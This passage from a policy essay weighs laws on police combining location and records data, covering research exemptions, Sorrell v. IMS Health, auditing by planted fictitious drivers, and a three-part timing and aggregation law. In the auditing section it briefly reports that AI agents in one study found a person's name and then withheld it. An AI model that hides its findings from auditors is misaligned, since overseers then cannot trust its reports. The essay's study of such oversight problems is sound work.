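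A general rule against combining data would also harm research and journalism. Epidemiologists link hospital records with addresses to find the causes of disease, and reporters compare company registers and property records to find out who owns what. The researchers who measured how easily AI agents can identify anonymous people had to identify some. The 1988 Act exempts matching for research and statistics if nobody uses the specific data to make decisions about particular people's rights or benefits. A health study would qualify, but a police contractor that called its profiles research would lose the exemption once an officer acted on one.

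That exemption would not help journalists, whose work is often about particular people. The simplest solution is to apply the rule only to government agencies, as Washington State does, because they can stop a car or cancel a benefit and a reporter cannot. This would also reduce the risk of a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law on free speech grounds because it restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for marketing. A state that restricted private analysis could face a similar challenge, but a legislature can limit what its own police do with data. Data brokers would still be free to build the profiles, so the law would also have to stop agencies from buying them.

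The hardest objection to answer is that inferences are difficult to audit. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that legal duties on inferences assume that somebody can find the inference, and that no legal regime explains how to prove one wrong. Although the receptionist could show that she is not a patient, a driver whom software rated as likely to commit a crime could not show that the rating was false. An auditor also cannot rely on the software's answers, because the agents that Wen and Li tested sometimes found a name and then withheld it.

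Auditors can catch most violations without reading a model's reasoning, by logging which records the software opened and what it passed on, and by testing it. An auditor might add 50 fictitious drivers with a clinic routine to the city's database and then look for them in the software's profiles and tips. Even if the software profiled only one driver in ten, it would have about a 0.5% chance of missing all 50. Such a test finds hidden profiling only if the auditor can see everything the city produces, and it cannot detect an officer who looks at two screens and draws the conclusion herself. A legislature worried about this should rely more on limits on keeping and joining records, which do not depend on anyone's reasoning.

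### Combining a timing rule with an aggregation rule

The example city could have a law with three parts. The first would allow live alerts only for people or cars listed on specified grounds, such as a theft or an abduction. The second would let officers with a recorded investigation retrieve up to 48 hours of one car's movements, with the total counted across all agencies and contractors, and require a warrant for more. The third would bar the city from building profiles of people who are not under suspicion, or having anyone else build them.

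Under this law, police could still receive the stolen-car alert. Use B would need a warrant, and Use C would be illegal. The man who attended three demonstrations and takes the same train every Tuesday would be protected in two ways. Police could not get a warrant for a month of his movements by showing that he went to demonstrations, and they could not put him on the list for a live alert.

The law needs the live part even if it already limits aggregation, because some live uses reveal very little and still do harm. Police who already know the organisers of a march could put their cars on a watch list and stop them on the way. Each alert would give one car's location at one moment, with no history and no joined data, so an aggregation rule would not apply. The live part would not cover a city that reviews everyone's records from the past month, so the law also needs the other two parts.

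The AI Act has parts of such a combination, but its identification rules, unlike Washington's law, are not triggered by linking tracking data to other data. Neither law would stop Use C as the city runs it now, with licence plates and shopping records, although European data protection law would make that use hard to justify.

A combined law is harder to write and to follow than a single rule, and officers could exploit its boundaries. For example, Washington's 48 hours run from when an agency first enrols a face template. An agency might delete the template after 47 hours, make a new one from fresh footage and claim that the clock had restarted. Counting time per person instead of per template would prevent this only if the agency could tell that both templates came from the same stranger.

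The profiling ban would also prevent untargeted searches that can find trafficking or widespread fraud. Lawmakers could keep some of these searches by adapting the 1988 procedure. An agency that wanted to search everybody's records for a pattern would have to publish an agreement stating the pattern, the sources and the expected error rate. The permission would expire after 18 months, and officials would have to verify each match before acting on it. Traffickers might read the agreement and change their habits, so the public version would have to omit some details. But Montana drivers would have learned from even a brief notice that the Border Patrol was using financial records to choose whom police should stop.
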